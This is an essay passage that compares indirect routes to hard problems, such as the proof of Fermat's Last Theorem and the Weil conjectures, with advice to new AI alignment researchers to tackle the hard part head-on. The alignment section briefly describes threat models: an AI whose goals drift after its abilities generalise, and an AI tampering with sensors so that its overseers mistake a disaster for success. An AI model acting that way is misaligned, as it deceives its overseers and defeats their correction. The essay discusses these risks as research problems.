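# Indirect attacks on central problems in mathematics and science, and what they imply for new alignment researchers

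## What counts as an indirect attack, and what are new alignment researchers told?

An indirect attack on a problem is work that solves the problem, or brings a solution nearer, while its immediate aim is something else. A head-on attack aims at the problem as stated. Indirect attacks have had well-known successes in mathematics and the sciences. For example, mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, by proving results about elliptic curves, which come from a certain kind of cubic equation in two unknowns. In AI alignment, a young field, some experienced researchers instead advise newcomers to find the hardest part of the problem and work on it directly. Using the history to argue against this advice requires establishing exactly what the advice is and in what way each historical case was indirect.

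### Alignment and its hard part

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers train a large model by running a procedure that adjusts an enormous number of internal parameters until the model's outputs score well. Nobody can yet read the finished parameters the way a programmer reads code, so developers cannot tell from good scores alone what the model will do in circumstances unlike the training ones. Supervisors can usually spot a mistake and retrain the model if it is less capable than they are, but they may not recognise the mistakes of a more capable one.

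The "hard part" of alignment is the difficulty that a researcher believes people must overcome to solve alignment. Researchers disagree about what it is. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives two examples in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022): understanding agency in general (roughly, what it is for a thing to pursue goals) and understanding what goes on inside trained networks. He describes a hard part as a constraint that people run into in one proposal after another, with no idea how to get past it. He thinks a problem that looks fairly solvable probably isn't a hard part.

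Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has a more specific candidate. In *On How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), he worries about what he calls the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. In his example, developers want an AI to fill as much of the universe as possible with diamond. Diamond is a simple concept, carbon atoms in a particular lattice, and the developers could train the system to make diamond-like things in many environments. Soares expects that after the turn the system would pursue something else, much as humans, whom natural selection shaped to leave descendants, invented birth control. He says nobody has much idea how to prevent this, even for a goal as simple as diamond.

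So "work on the hard part" does not name a topic, and two newcomers who both follow the instruction can end up in areas so different that they never read each other's papers.

### The advice to go straight at it

Wentworth wrote his 2022 post because people kept asking what he thought of their project ideas. His first principle is to tackle "Hamming problems", a name that comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who pressed colleagues to say what the most important problems in their field were and why they were not working on them. The failure that Wentworth sees most often is a search for clever ways to avoid doing hard things. Most commonly, people propose to leave the hard parts to some future AI and to align only that AI. Others argue that there is no time for the hard parts and carry on as if alignment could do without them. Still others go into field-building and hope that someone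 they recruit will do it. (He admits that these are not the most charitable summaries.)

He sees some value in trying naive ideas, mainly because their failures show where the constraints lie. But he thinks alignment is past that stage, and that newcomers can save several years by looking for the hard parts from the start. When a workaround fails, he argues, the field is no closer to solving the problem it was meant to avoid. He also thinks alignment research mostly doesn't build on earlier alignment research because researchers avoid the hard parts. That explanation is a conjecture. Disagreement about what the hard part is could be enough to keep results from accumulating.

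Two years later Wentworth was much more pessimistic. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he subtitled a postmortem, starts from the claim that most of the field is "streetlighting". The word comes from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and searches for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth doesn't defend the claim there, but gives two explanations of how streetlighting could have come about.

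One is selection. Two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field through the usual training programmes or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has represented about the world, including things its supervisors cannot check. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the truth more easily. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets some toy results. In Wentworth's opinion, they don't help solve any probable bottleneck, but they are tangible, so Bob keeps going and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a whole field, most of the people who remain are working on things where it is easy to show progress.

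Wentworth points out that under this model the easy things could still be the right things to work on, and this concession matters more than he acknowledges. If selection would make a topic popular whether or not it was valuable, then its popularity is poor evidence that it is valuable or that it is worthless. The story of Alice and Bob gives a reason to distrust the field's consensus, but no independent reason to think that Bob chose badly. That conclusion rests on Wentworth's prior judgement of debate.

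His other explanation concerns individual psychology. Carol, also imaginary, starts on ELK and notices the problem of sensor tampering. People judge what an AI system has done partly by what cameras and other instruments show them. If the system interferes with the instruments, a disaster and a success can look identical, both to the people watching and to the training procedure that relies on their judgement. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. Wentworth considers this the first time she thinks about the real problem. She sees no way to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by adding a simplifying assumption and declaring the problem impossible without it, or by saying that the easier version will give useful marginal progress or help with near-term AI systems, which can then do the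 rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she just does not ask whether solving the easier problem would help with the real one, and neither do her colleagues.

Wentworth says he is speculating about other people's thoughts. He mentions one informal trial, a workshop where people tried to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move, and "apparently" they very reliably added convenient assumptions. A second-hand remark about a puzzle game is weak evidence for a diagnosis of a research field, though most people who have been stuck on a problem will recognise Carol's behaviour.

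His remedy might also surprise a newcomer who has read the 2022 post, because he recommends that Carol gain technical skill rather than try harder. He says that people who can see footholds do not flinch, and that seeing them takes about the technical level of a physics postdoc. He stresses the level and not the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried to train people who lacked the background and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". His evidence that physicists do better is his own impression, drawn partly from the ILIAD conference on alignment theory, whose participants had presumably chosen to go because they already liked the hard problems. Still, many beginners could follow the advice in *The Field of AI Alignment* only by a detour, such as four years spent learning physics, during which they would not be working on alignment.

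Soares reaches a similar verdict on the field by asking whether each research proposal he knows of would solve the sharp left turn if it worked as its proposers hope. By his rough count, three lines of research with MIRI support attack part of the hard problem, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. Two more might add a little safety if somebody else solved the core problem. Nine or more assume the problem away or try to get around it. He puts training an AI to be truthful in this last group, because one would first need to know how to keep a highly capable system pointed at anything, including truth. He also includes Eric Drexler's plan to divide AI into many narrow services, which he sees as an attempt to avoid building the dangerous kind of system.

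Soares hedges this a great deal. Most of the dialogues in the post are with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warns that he has probably misrepresented some of them. He thinks a solution to the sharp left turn is necessary but not sufficient, and he mentions in a footnote that he spent a few years on the problem and failed. He is glad that some people try to route around it, but he is alarmed by how few work on it directly, since he regards it as "normally hard" and thinks hardly anyone is trying. He would feel better about a hundred fairly uncorrelated attempts by two hundred people, even if he expected each one to fail. His complaint is about how the field spreads its effort, and it does not follow that every newcomer should drop what they are doing. More recently he has also pressed for political limits. In a book with Yudkowsky, reviewed in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*,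 he argues that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 graphics chips without international monitoring.

### Christiano's reply

The first comment under Soares's post is a long reply from Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) who had earlier run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Christiano had a stake because ELK was ARC's project, and Soares had listed it among the nine or more projects that he thought missed the point.

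Christiano recommends that researchers identify "the hardest concrete difficulties we can understand" and try to make progress on those. He advises them to accept that other problems will turn up later, and not to give up on a direction until they can see fairly precisely where it gets stuck. He thinks Soares relies on an intuition about the hard part that has been tested little by experiment or formal reasoning, and that is too imprecise for anyone to use in choosing what to work on. By contrast, he says, ARC's researchers write down particular ways in which a system's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as through a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, longer chains of logical deduction, or trial and error after deployment. They then ask whether a given alignment method would extend along with those abilities. They list the gaps where it would not, and work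 on the ones that known techniques seem least likely to close.

Later in the thread, Wentworth objected that Christiano's procedure assumes finding a faithful concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. If it is, people who work only on what they can already make concrete will fail automatically. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that one can give examples of the difficulty and show how it makes particular plans fail, not that the problem is formal. He said he had seen no such examples for the sharp left turn, since existing plans fail for more basic reasons.

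The two disagree about how a researcher should approach the hard part and how much weight to give a hunch about it that nobody can yet articulate. Neither tells newcomers to ignore the hard part, and Christiano even orders his list of gaps from hardest to easiest.

### Four forms of indirect attack

*Reduction* means showing that a solution to a problem would follow from a different statement, then trying to prove that statement. Once mathematicians knew that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from the modularity conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves, they could work on the conjecture instead of Fermat's equation.

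*Theory-building* means developing general concepts and tools, with the problem in view, before trying to solve it. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck compared it to a rising sea that slowly covers whatever resists. A commenter under Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* gave the example of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 99. One can do 98 separate additions, or one can ask how to add any evenly spaced list and notice that the first and last terms have the same sum as the second and second-to-last, and so on inwards. Here there are 49 pairs that each add up to 100, with 50 left over in the middle, so the total is 4,950. The commenter connected this with what George Pólya called the inventor's paradox, that the more ambitious plan may have the better chance of success.

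In *transfer*, someone solves a problem with methods developed for questions in another field. Greek geometers wanted a way to cut any angle into three equal parts with an unmarked ruler and a compass. More than two thousand years later, algebra was used to prove that no such way exists, which no attempt at a construction could have shown. Starting from a segment of length 1, ruler and compass can produce only lengths that can be calculated using ordinary arithmetic and repeated square roots. Cutting a 60-degree angle in three would require constructing the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a root of the equation 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0 and cannot be calculated that way.

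A *by-product* is a solution to a problem that comes from work done without that problem in mind. Wilhelm Röntgen was studying electrical discharges in glass tubes in 1895 when he came across X-rays. He had not been looking for a medical instrument, but X-rays soon let doctors see broken bones without cutting patients open, which they had long wanted to do.

Real cases often combine types, and a long one may contain all four. The labels describe individual people's work better than they describe the whole history of a problem.

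### Indirect in method, indirect in aim

These forms differ in whether the researcher is aiming at the problem, and that determines what each can show about the advice. In reduction and theory-building, the researcher still aims at the problem but takes a long route, which is indirectness of method. A by-product comes from work aimed at something else, which is indirectness of aim. Transfer has to be judged person by person. Most of the algebra behind the trisection proof came from people who wanted to solve equations rather than settle the Greek problem, but whoever then applied it to angles was aiming at that problem.

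The advice to newcomers can also mean two things. It can mean that they should keep the hard part in view and choose work that bears on it, or that they should spend their time trying to solve the hard part as it stands. Wentworth's phrase about directly tackling the hard things sounds like the second, but his examples of good work fit the first much better. One project he describes with approval looks at whether trained networks that divide into separate modules also tend to sit in broad peaks in the space of possible parameter settings, where many parameters can change without hurting performance. That project doesn't try to align a superhuman AI. To justify such a project, he asks for an intuitive story about what the researcher is looking for, because without one people lose track of the larger goal and end up cataloguing useless patterns. His own research on abstraction also started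 this way, with examples and a loose idea about which information stays relevant far from its source, and he put most of the work into building a theory that states the idea precisely. Soares doubts that this line of work will succeed but still counts it as an attack on the real problem.

A mathematician who spends twenty years on general theory in order to prove one conjecture has therefore done what Wentworth recommends. Such a career is evidence against the cruder advice that beginners should attempt a full solution straight away, but not against telling them to keep the hard part in view. Only indirectness of aim can count against Wentworth's advice, because only in those cases would someone who followed it have done different work. For example, a physician in 1890 who thought every day about how to see inside the living body would have had no particular reason to study discharge tubes,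 which led to the discovery of X-rays.

The distinction is hard to apply to living researchers. "The easier version will make useful marginal progress" is one of Carol's rationalisations, but an honest theory-builder would say it too. Having the hard part in mind while doing something else is not enough to tell them apart. Soares asks a more useful question of each proposal: if the work succeeds on its own terms, will the hard part be any smaller? Someone who has proved a reduction can answer yes and show why. A theory-builder can usually offer only a judgement, which colleagues may reasonably dispute for years. Röntgen could not have said in 1894 what his tubes would do for broken bones.

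## How did elliptic curves settle Fermat's Last Theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. (For n = 2 there are infinitely many, such as 3² + 4² = 5².) The French lawyer Pierre de Fermat wrote the claim in the margin of a book in about 1637 and added that he had a marvellous proof but no room for it. Most mathematicians think he was mistaken, according to the science magazine Nautilus. Andrew Wiles, then at Princeton, completed the first proof in 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The proof works by reduction. Wiles proved enough of the modularity conjecture for Fermat's claim to follow.

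### One exponent at a time

Fermat did leave a proof for n = 4, using a method he called infinite descent. *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Corry, 2007) recounts how it comes from the result that no right-angled triangle with whole-number sides has an area that is a perfect square. In modern notation, suppose there were such a triangle, and cancel any factor its sides share. An old formula then gives the two shorter sides as m² − k² and 2mk, where m and k are whole numbers with no common factor, exactly one of them even. The area is mk(m + k)(m − k). No two of these four factors share a common factor, so each must be a square for their product to be a square. Write m = r², m + k = u² and m − k = v². Then (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2 are the shorter sides of another right-angled triangle, whose longest side is r and whose area is k/4, also a square. This triangle is smaller than the first.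 Repeating the step would produce smaller and smaller whole-number triangles forever, which is impossible. Much the same argument shows that the difference between two fourth powers is never a square, and therefore never a fourth power.

Fermat's proof for n = 4 left only the odd prime exponents to settle. Every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for any exponent gives a solution for each of its divisors. For example, a solution for n = 12 would give one for n = 4, because x¹² = (x³)⁴.

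Proofs for individual exponents came slowly. Leonhard Euler told a friend in 1753 that he could prove the cases n = 3 and n = 4, but the two proofs were so different that he saw no way to generalize them. His published proof for n = 3 contains a mistake, which can be repaired with an idea from elsewhere in his work. Adrien-Marie Legendre and Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proved the case n = 5 in 1825, and Gabriel Lamé proved n = 7 in 1839. Sophie Germain, who taught herself mathematics at home because the institutions of the day did not admit women, was the first to have a strategy for all exponents. She separated the solutions in which n divides none of x, y and z from those in which it divides one of them. She ruled out the first kind whenever n and 2n + 1 are both prime, and used further conditions to rule it out for every prime n below 197. The second kind was much harder to rule out.

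In March 1847 Lamé told the Paris Academy that he was close to a proof for every exponent. He took a complex number r whose n-th power is 1 and split the left side of the equation into n factors:

xⁿ + yⁿ = (x + y)(x + ry)(x + r²y) … (x + rⁿ⁻¹y)

If whole numbers with no common factor multiply to give an n-th power, each of them is an n-th power. Lamé wanted to apply this rule to his new factors and then run a descent. But the rule depends on each number having only one factorisation into primes, which can fail in larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. In May one of Lamé's colleagues read out a letter from Ernst Kummer in Germany, who had published a paper three years earlier showing that unique factorisation fails in the systems Lamé was using.

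Kummer had also found a partial remedy. He introduced "ideal" factors, which are not numbers in the system but behave as if they were. In the example, all four factors of 6 split into ideal ones, and the two factorisations become the same one in a different order. With this theory he proved Fermat's claim for every prime exponent that is "regular", meaning that it does not divide a certain number measuring how badly unique factorisation fails. Wiles said in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016) that this covered every prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. In 1857 Kummer published separate arguments for those three, which contained errors that later mathematicians corrected.

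In the twentieth century others took the calculations much further, eventually by computer. But there are infinitely many primes, and Kummer could only assume that infinitely many are regular. Wiles said that people kept refining the old methods, but that the refinements didn't seem as if they would ever lead to a solution.

### Elliptic curves, modular forms and the conjecture that joins them

An elliptic curve over the rational numbers can be written as y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers or fractions and the right-hand side has no repeated root. Number theorists want to find its rational solutions. A line through two of them usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate many, but no method has been proven to find them all for every curve.

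Solutions are easier to count "modulo" a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Ribet (1995), in *Galois Representations and Modular Forms*, uses the curve y² + y = x³ − x², which can be rewritten in the usual form. Modulo 2, x and y can only be 0 or 1, and all four combinations satisfy the equation. By convention, one also counts a point at infinity, which makes five. Modulo a prime ℓ, one expects roughly ℓ + 1 points, and the quantity of interest is ℓ + 1 minus the actual count.

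Now take an expression that seems to have nothing to do with the curve, and multiply it out:

q(1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³)²(1 − q³³)² … = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ − …

| Prime ℓ | Points on the curve modulo ℓ | ℓ + 1 minus the number of points | Coefficient of the ℓ-th power of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 | −2 |

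The last two columns agree at every prime except 11, where the curve degenerates and the comparison needs separate treatment. Ribet calls the identity astounding.

The infinite product is a modular form. If one puts q = e^(2πiz), it becomes a function f of a complex number z with positive imaginary part, and this function has a great deal of symmetry:

f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)² f(z)

for all whole numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc = 1 and c is a multiple of 11. The exponent 2 is the *weight* of the form and 11 is its *level*. (A further condition, on the function's behaviour at the edge of its domain, makes it a "cusp form", the only kind that matters here.) Such functions are scarce. For each level one can calculate how many independent forms of weight 2 exist. At level 11 there is one, and at every level from 1 to 10 there are none.

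The modularity conjecture is that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a corresponding modular form. Each curve has a whole number called its *conductor*, whose prime factors are the primes where the curve degenerates. The corresponding form has weight 2 and level equal to the conductor, and its coefficients match the curve's point counts at every prime that doesn't divide the conductor. Mathematicians call a curve with such a form modular. Yutaka Taniyama suggested a vague version of the conjecture in the 1950s, Goro Shimura made it precise, and André Weil found a way to check it in detail on examples. Wiles recalled that by then professional mathematicians had nearly forgotten Fermat's problem.

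### From a solution to a curve that cannot exist

The link between the two came in the mid-1980s. Suppose that Fermat was wrong, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, where a, b and c are non-zero whole numbers with no common factor and b is even. Gerhard Frey, a German mathematician, considered the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

Yves Hellegouarch had studied similar curves in the 1970s, but Frey saw that this one looked too strange to be modular.

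The curve is strange because of its discriminant, a number that is zero when the equation degenerates. For a cubic of this shape, the discriminant is 16 times the product of the squares of the differences between the roots. The roots are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ, so the differences are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ. The last of these equals cᵖ by Fermat's equation, so the discriminant is 16(abc)²ᵖ. A change of variables reduces it to its smallest possible value, (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, which is a perfect p-th power apart from the power of 2. The conductor, by contrast, is only the product of the distinct primes that divide abc.

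Explaining why that should be impossible takes one more idea, the *Galois representation*. The construction with lines gives a way to add two points on an elliptic curve. If we allow complex coordinates, the curve has exactly p² points (counting the one at infinity) for which p copies of the point add up to zero. Their coordinates are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The symmetries of these roots, which form a Galois group, move the p² points among themselves, and we can write each movement as a two-by-two table of remainders modulo p. This system of tables is the curve's Galois representation modulo p. It determines the curve's point counts modulo p, and modular forms have Galois representations too. A curve's representation ordinarily has a property called ramification at each prime where the curve degenerates. At a prime other than p, the ramification disappears if the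 prime's exponent in the discriminant is a multiple of p. This happens for Frey's curve at every odd prime dividing abc except p itself, where a similar but subtler condition holds. Its representation modulo p therefore looks like that of a curve that degenerates only at 2.

In a letter of August 1985, the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre identified what was missing from Frey's argument. He conjectured that if a modular form has a representation that is unramified at a prime dividing the form's level only once, then, under mild conditions, a form whose level is the original level divided by that prime has the same representation. People nicknamed this conjecture "epsilon" because they expected it to be easy. Ribet did not prove it until the following year, and his proof was also indirect. To remove a prime from the level, he introduced a second prime and compared ordinary modular curves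 with curves that come from quaternion algebras, number systems in which the order of multiplication matters.

If Frey's curve were modular, it would correspond to a modular form of weight 2 whose level is the product of all the primes dividing abc. Ribet's theorem lets one remove the odd primes from the level in turn until only 2 is left, so there would have to be a form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so Frey's curve is not modular. (In his 2016 interview Wiles says the level comes down to one, where there are no such forms either, but Ribet's own account has 2.) If every elliptic curve is modular, then Frey's curve cannot exist and Fermat's equation has no solution.

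### How Wiles proved enough of the conjecture

Frey's curve is *semistable*, which means that no prime divides its conductor more than once, so Fermat's Last Theorem needed only the semistable case. Wiles set out to prove a general statement about such curves, one that does not involve Fermat's equation. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) emphasizes that his theorem is independent of the Frey curve.

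Wiles took a single prime, normally 3, and looked at the points of an elliptic curve that give zero when multiplied by 3, then by 9, 27 and so on. Each of these sets of points has its own Galois representation. Together, the representations determine the point counts exactly, because two different whole numbers leave different remainders when divided by some power of 3. To prove that the curve is modular, it is enough to match the whole sequence of representations with the sequence that comes from a modular form.

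Wiles could get the bottom of the tower from existing theorems. The 48 invertible two-by-two tables modulo 3 form a *solvable* group, meaning one that can be built up in stages from groups where the order of operations makes no difference. Results of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell on solvable groups of this kind show that the representation modulo 3 comes from a modular form. For primes from 5 onwards, the corresponding groups are not solvable, so this argument does not work.

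Wiles's own contribution was going up the tower. He largely put the original curve aside and considered every way of extending the bottom representation upwards, subject to conditions that extensions from modular forms satisfy. Barry Mazur, with whom Wiles had worked at Harvard, had shown how to combine all such extensions into a single ring, called R. A second ring, T, does the same for the extensions that come from modular forms. Every modular extension is allowed, so T can be no larger than R. If the two are equal, every allowed extension is modular, including the curve's own.

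To compare the extensions with the modular forms, Wiles began with the strictest possible conditions on the extensions and relaxed them a little at a time. Each relaxation allows more extensions, and he could bound the increase from above. He then had to show that the number of modular forms grew at least as fast. He did this using congruences between forms of different levels, a large generalisation of earlier work by Ribet.

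The argument needs a curve's representation modulo 3 to be irreducible (roughly, not made up of two simpler ones), and for some curves it isn't. For those curves, Wiles used the representation modulo 5 instead. For each one, he found a second semistable curve with the same representation modulo 5 but an irreducible representation modulo 3. The argument starting at 3 proves that the second curve is modular, so the representation modulo 5 that the two curves share is modular too. The lifting argument can then start from that shared representation and prove that the first curve is modular. The few curves whose representations are reducible modulo both 3 and 5 are not semistable, so the proof doesn't need to cover them.

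Wiles announced all this in three lectures at Cambridge in June 1993. Over the summer Nick Katz, one of the manuscript's six referees, went through his part line by line with Luc Illusie and sent Wiles a query whenever they got stuck. In late August one of his answers did not satisfy them. The problem was in the upper bound for the strictest case, which Wiles had tried to obtain with a construction called an Euler system. He worked on it alone for months and then with Taylor. As Nautilus tells it, he was close to giving up in September 1994 when he took a last look at why the method had failed. He saw that he could get the bound with an approach from Iwasawa theory that he had dropped three years before.

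The repair relied on Wiles's observation, made early in the project, that the bound would follow if certain rings of type T were "complete intersections", meaning that they can be defined with as few equations as possible. He and Taylor proved that the rings have this property in a joint paper, which appeared alongside Wiles's own paper in 1995. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor later extended the method to every elliptic curve over the rational numbers. Wiles said in 2016 that others had since made arguments like his original one work in every neighbouring case but not in the one he had needed, and that nobody knew why.

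For about a year, Fermat's Last Theorem was unproved again, but Wiles's work still had value. Ribet lectured on it in August 1994, before the repair, and reported that Wiles had produced the first infinite family of modular elliptic curves in which no two are equivalent even over the complex numbers. *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, by Rubin and Silverberg, separates the results that depended on the missing calculation from those that did not. A partial result on modularity is still a theorem that people can use. Partial results on Fermat's equation had also accumulated over the years, but proving the claim for one exponent gave little help with the next.

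### Which problem was anyone attacking?

In the interview, Wiles calls the modularity conjecture "a very, very central problem" and a roadblock in the middle of modern mathematics. He says one could have left Fermat's problem aside almost forever. Corry is harsher, calling the theorem "rather esoteric", with no applications inside or outside mathematics. On this view, mathematicians solved a famous side problem by working on a central one.

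Frey, Serre and Ribet had Fermat's Last Theorem in mind and looked for another result that would imply it, so their attack was indirect only in its method. Taniyama, Shimura and Weil were trying to understand elliptic curves. Langlands and Tunnell published their results before Frey wrote his manuscript, so they cannot have intended them for this use. These five contributed to Fermat's problem as a by-product of other work.

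Wiles fits neither group. He had wanted to prove the theorem since he was ten, but set it aside when he became a professional mathematician, and became an expert on elliptic curves and modular forms for other reasons. The International Mathematical Union's short biography of him calls it "an amazing twist of fate" that the proof turned out to need these subjects. When he learned of Ribet's theorem in 1986, he turned to the modularity conjecture and worked on almost nothing else for seven years. The Abel Prize committee (2016) notes that people at the time widely believed the conjecture to be completely inaccessible. Wiles says he began with no idea how to approach it, or even which branch of mathematics the answer would come from. His route to Fermat's Last Theorem was indirect, but he attacked the modularity conjecture about as directly as anyone could.

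This makes the case hard to use against Wentworth's advice. A number theorist in 1980 who asked which problems in the field were most important, as Wentworth recommends, could well have answered "modularity" and would have had little reason to say "Fermat". Following the advice would have led that person to work on what eventually solved both. Wiles also saw the choice as fairly safe. Even if the work had never led to a proof of Fermat, he said, "It was a great thing to work on anyway".

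The case better supports the narrower claim that people focused only on Fermat's equation could not see the route to a proof until most of that route existed. Someone in 1970 who cared only about the equation would probably have spent the next fifteen years refining Kummer's methods, since nothing then known gave a good reason to study the modularity conjecture instead. Frey later supplied that reason, and he could do so only because other people had spent decades studying elliptic curves for their own sake.

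Still, Wiles might never have started on the modularity conjecture if Fermat's Last Theorem had not been famous. He had known of the conjecture for years but left it alone until Ribet connected it to Fermat's problem, which he had loved as a boy. Fermat's problem had little importance in itself, but it led Wiles to spend seven years on an important one that most of his colleagues thought hopeless.

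### Did attempts on Fermat create algebraic number theory?

A popular story holds instead that direct attacks on Fermat's equation were worthwhile because, although they failed, they produced a whole field. Rubin and Silverberg write that much of modern number theory "has been built on attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem", and Nautilus describes deep theories emerging from the failed attempts. The main example is Kummer, whose letter had refuted Lamé's attempted proof of Fermat's theorem. His ideal factors grew into algebraic number theory, the study of number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers. If Kummer invented ideal factors to prove Fermat's theorem, then a direct attack on a famous problem gave mathematics one of its most useful theories.

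Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading number theorist of the generation before Kummer, did not think the problem worth that sort of effort. When the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers tried to interest him in it in 1816, Gauss replied that such an isolated proposition had little interest for him, since he could easily write down many others that nobody could prove or disprove. He hoped to extend arithmetic into a much larger theory, in which Fermat's theorem would appear "only as one of the least interesting corollaries" (quoted in Today in Science History). His dismissal may partly reflect his own failure to prove the theorem, because a sketch of a proof for n = 5 turned up among his papers. But his 1801 book on number theory does not mention the theorem, as Corry points out in *Calculating the Limits of Poetic License*, and David Hilbert's survey of the field in the 1890s gives it only about a page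 and a half. Gauss never built the theory he hoped for, but he was right that Fermat's theorem would follow from something much more general.

Gauss did care about reciprocity. For two different odd primes p and q, one can ask whether p leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by q, and whether q does when divided by p. The two answers differ if both primes are 3 more than a multiple of 4, and agree otherwise. Gauss proved this law in eight ways, looking for a method that would extend from squares to higher powers. For fourth powers, he found he needed a larger number system, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1.

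Kummer was working on the same programme. According to Corry, who draws on Harold Edwards's research from the 1970s, Kummer thought of Fermat's theorem as a curiosity and of the higher reciprocity laws as the summit of number theory. He discovered the failure of unique factorisation during long calculations aimed at those laws. Between 1844 and 1859 he published a long series of papers on reciprocity, but only two short ones applying ideal factors to Fermat's theorem. *Fragments of a History of the Concept of Ideal* (2023) reports that when Kummer presented his ideal factors in March 1846, he compared the need for them to the need that had led Gauss to the numbers a + bi in his work on fourth powers.

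This revision can go too far, because Kummer most likely had Fermat somewhere in mind when he built the theory for reciprocity, though that is a much weaker claim than the popular story. Leopold Kronecker, Kummer's pupil and later his closest friend, said that Kummer had applications to Fermat in mind while he developed the theory. *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* (2011) rejects the claim that Fermat was his only motive and traces the theory to earlier work by Carl Jacobi, but it argues that nobody can simply dismiss Kronecker's testimony. Kummer also discussed his ideas with Dirichlet, who had proved the cases n = 5 and n = 14 and would hardly have missed the connection. Kummer's silence about Fermat before 1847 proves little, because a mathematician who thinks he is close to a famous result may well keep quiet until he has it. That year he wrote to Paris that the application had occupied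 him for some time.

Later events also count against that story. Kummer had left a clear programme for continuing work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which was to find the irregular primes and prove the theorem for each one. According to Corry, very few number theorists took it up in the following decades. Richard Dedekind and Kronecker developed ideal factors into a general theory, but attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem played no part in their work.

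Corry argues more broadly that Fermat's problem was marginal for most of its history. He finds only three people who gave it a substantial part of their lives: Germain, Wiles and Harry Vandiver, an American who worked in Kummer's tradition. Legendre, who later published some of Germain's results, advised her in 1819 to spend her time on something more useful. If Corry is right, mathematicians tried less hard over three and a half centuries than is usually thought, and their long failure is weaker evidence against direct attack than it looks. But he admits that mathematicians rarely publish attempts that get nowhere, so a thin record may hide a lot of effort, and that some may have stayed away because they could see how hard the problem was. Wiles does not believe that more effort would have solved it in the nineteenth century, at least not in the way he did, because too much of the necessary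 mathematics was missing.

Some of the mathematics that filled the gap did grow out of Kummer's work. In the twentieth century Kenkichi Iwasawa arranged the number systems that Kummer had studied individually into infinite towers. Wiles had worked on Iwasawa's theory before he began on modularity. He first approached the conjecture through that theory, and in September 1994 he used it to see how to repair his proof.

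## Did Grothendieck's general theory solve the Weil conjectures?

Alexander Grothendieck's general theory led to proofs of most of the Weil conjectures and supplied nearly everything needed for the last and hardest one. That proof also needed an idea from an older, more concrete part of number theory that Grothendieck did not know. The conjectures, which André Weil published in 1949, are about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. To match an elliptic curve with a modular form, mathematicians count the curve's points modulo one prime after another. Weil instead kept the prime fixed and counted solutions in larger and larger number systems.

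### One curve over larger and larger fields

The curve y² = x³ + x + 1 has nine points when we work with remainders modulo 5, counting the point at infinity. The only squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4. At x = 0, 2, 3 and 4, the right-hand side equals 1, 1, 1 and 4, each of which has two square roots, so these values of x give eight points. At x = 1 it equals 3, which has no square root.

Nine is 3 more than 5 + 1. We use this 3 and the prime 5 as coefficients in the polynomial T² + 3T + 5. Its roots, α and β, are (−3 ± i√11)/2, and both have absolute value √5.

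The remainders modulo 5 form a field, which means that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide them. None of them squares to 2, so one can add a new number √2, much as one adds i to the real numbers. The result is a field of 25 elements, each of the form a + b√2. The curve has more points here. For example, x = 1 now gives two, because (2√2)² = 8, which leaves remainder 3. In the same way one can build fields with 125 elements, 625 elements and so on. Over the field with 5ˢ elements, the number of points is

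5ˢ + 1 − αˢ − βˢ

For s = 2, α² + β² = (α + β)² − 2αβ = 9 − 10 = −1, so the formula predicts 27 points. A direct count also gives 27, with ten points whose x is one of the original five remainders, sixteen whose x is one of the twenty new values, and one point at infinity.

| Elements in the field | Elements plus one | Points on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 25 | 26 | 27 |
| 125 | 126 | 108 |
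| 625 | 626 | 675 |

So the count over the smallest field determines all the others.

### What Weil conjectured

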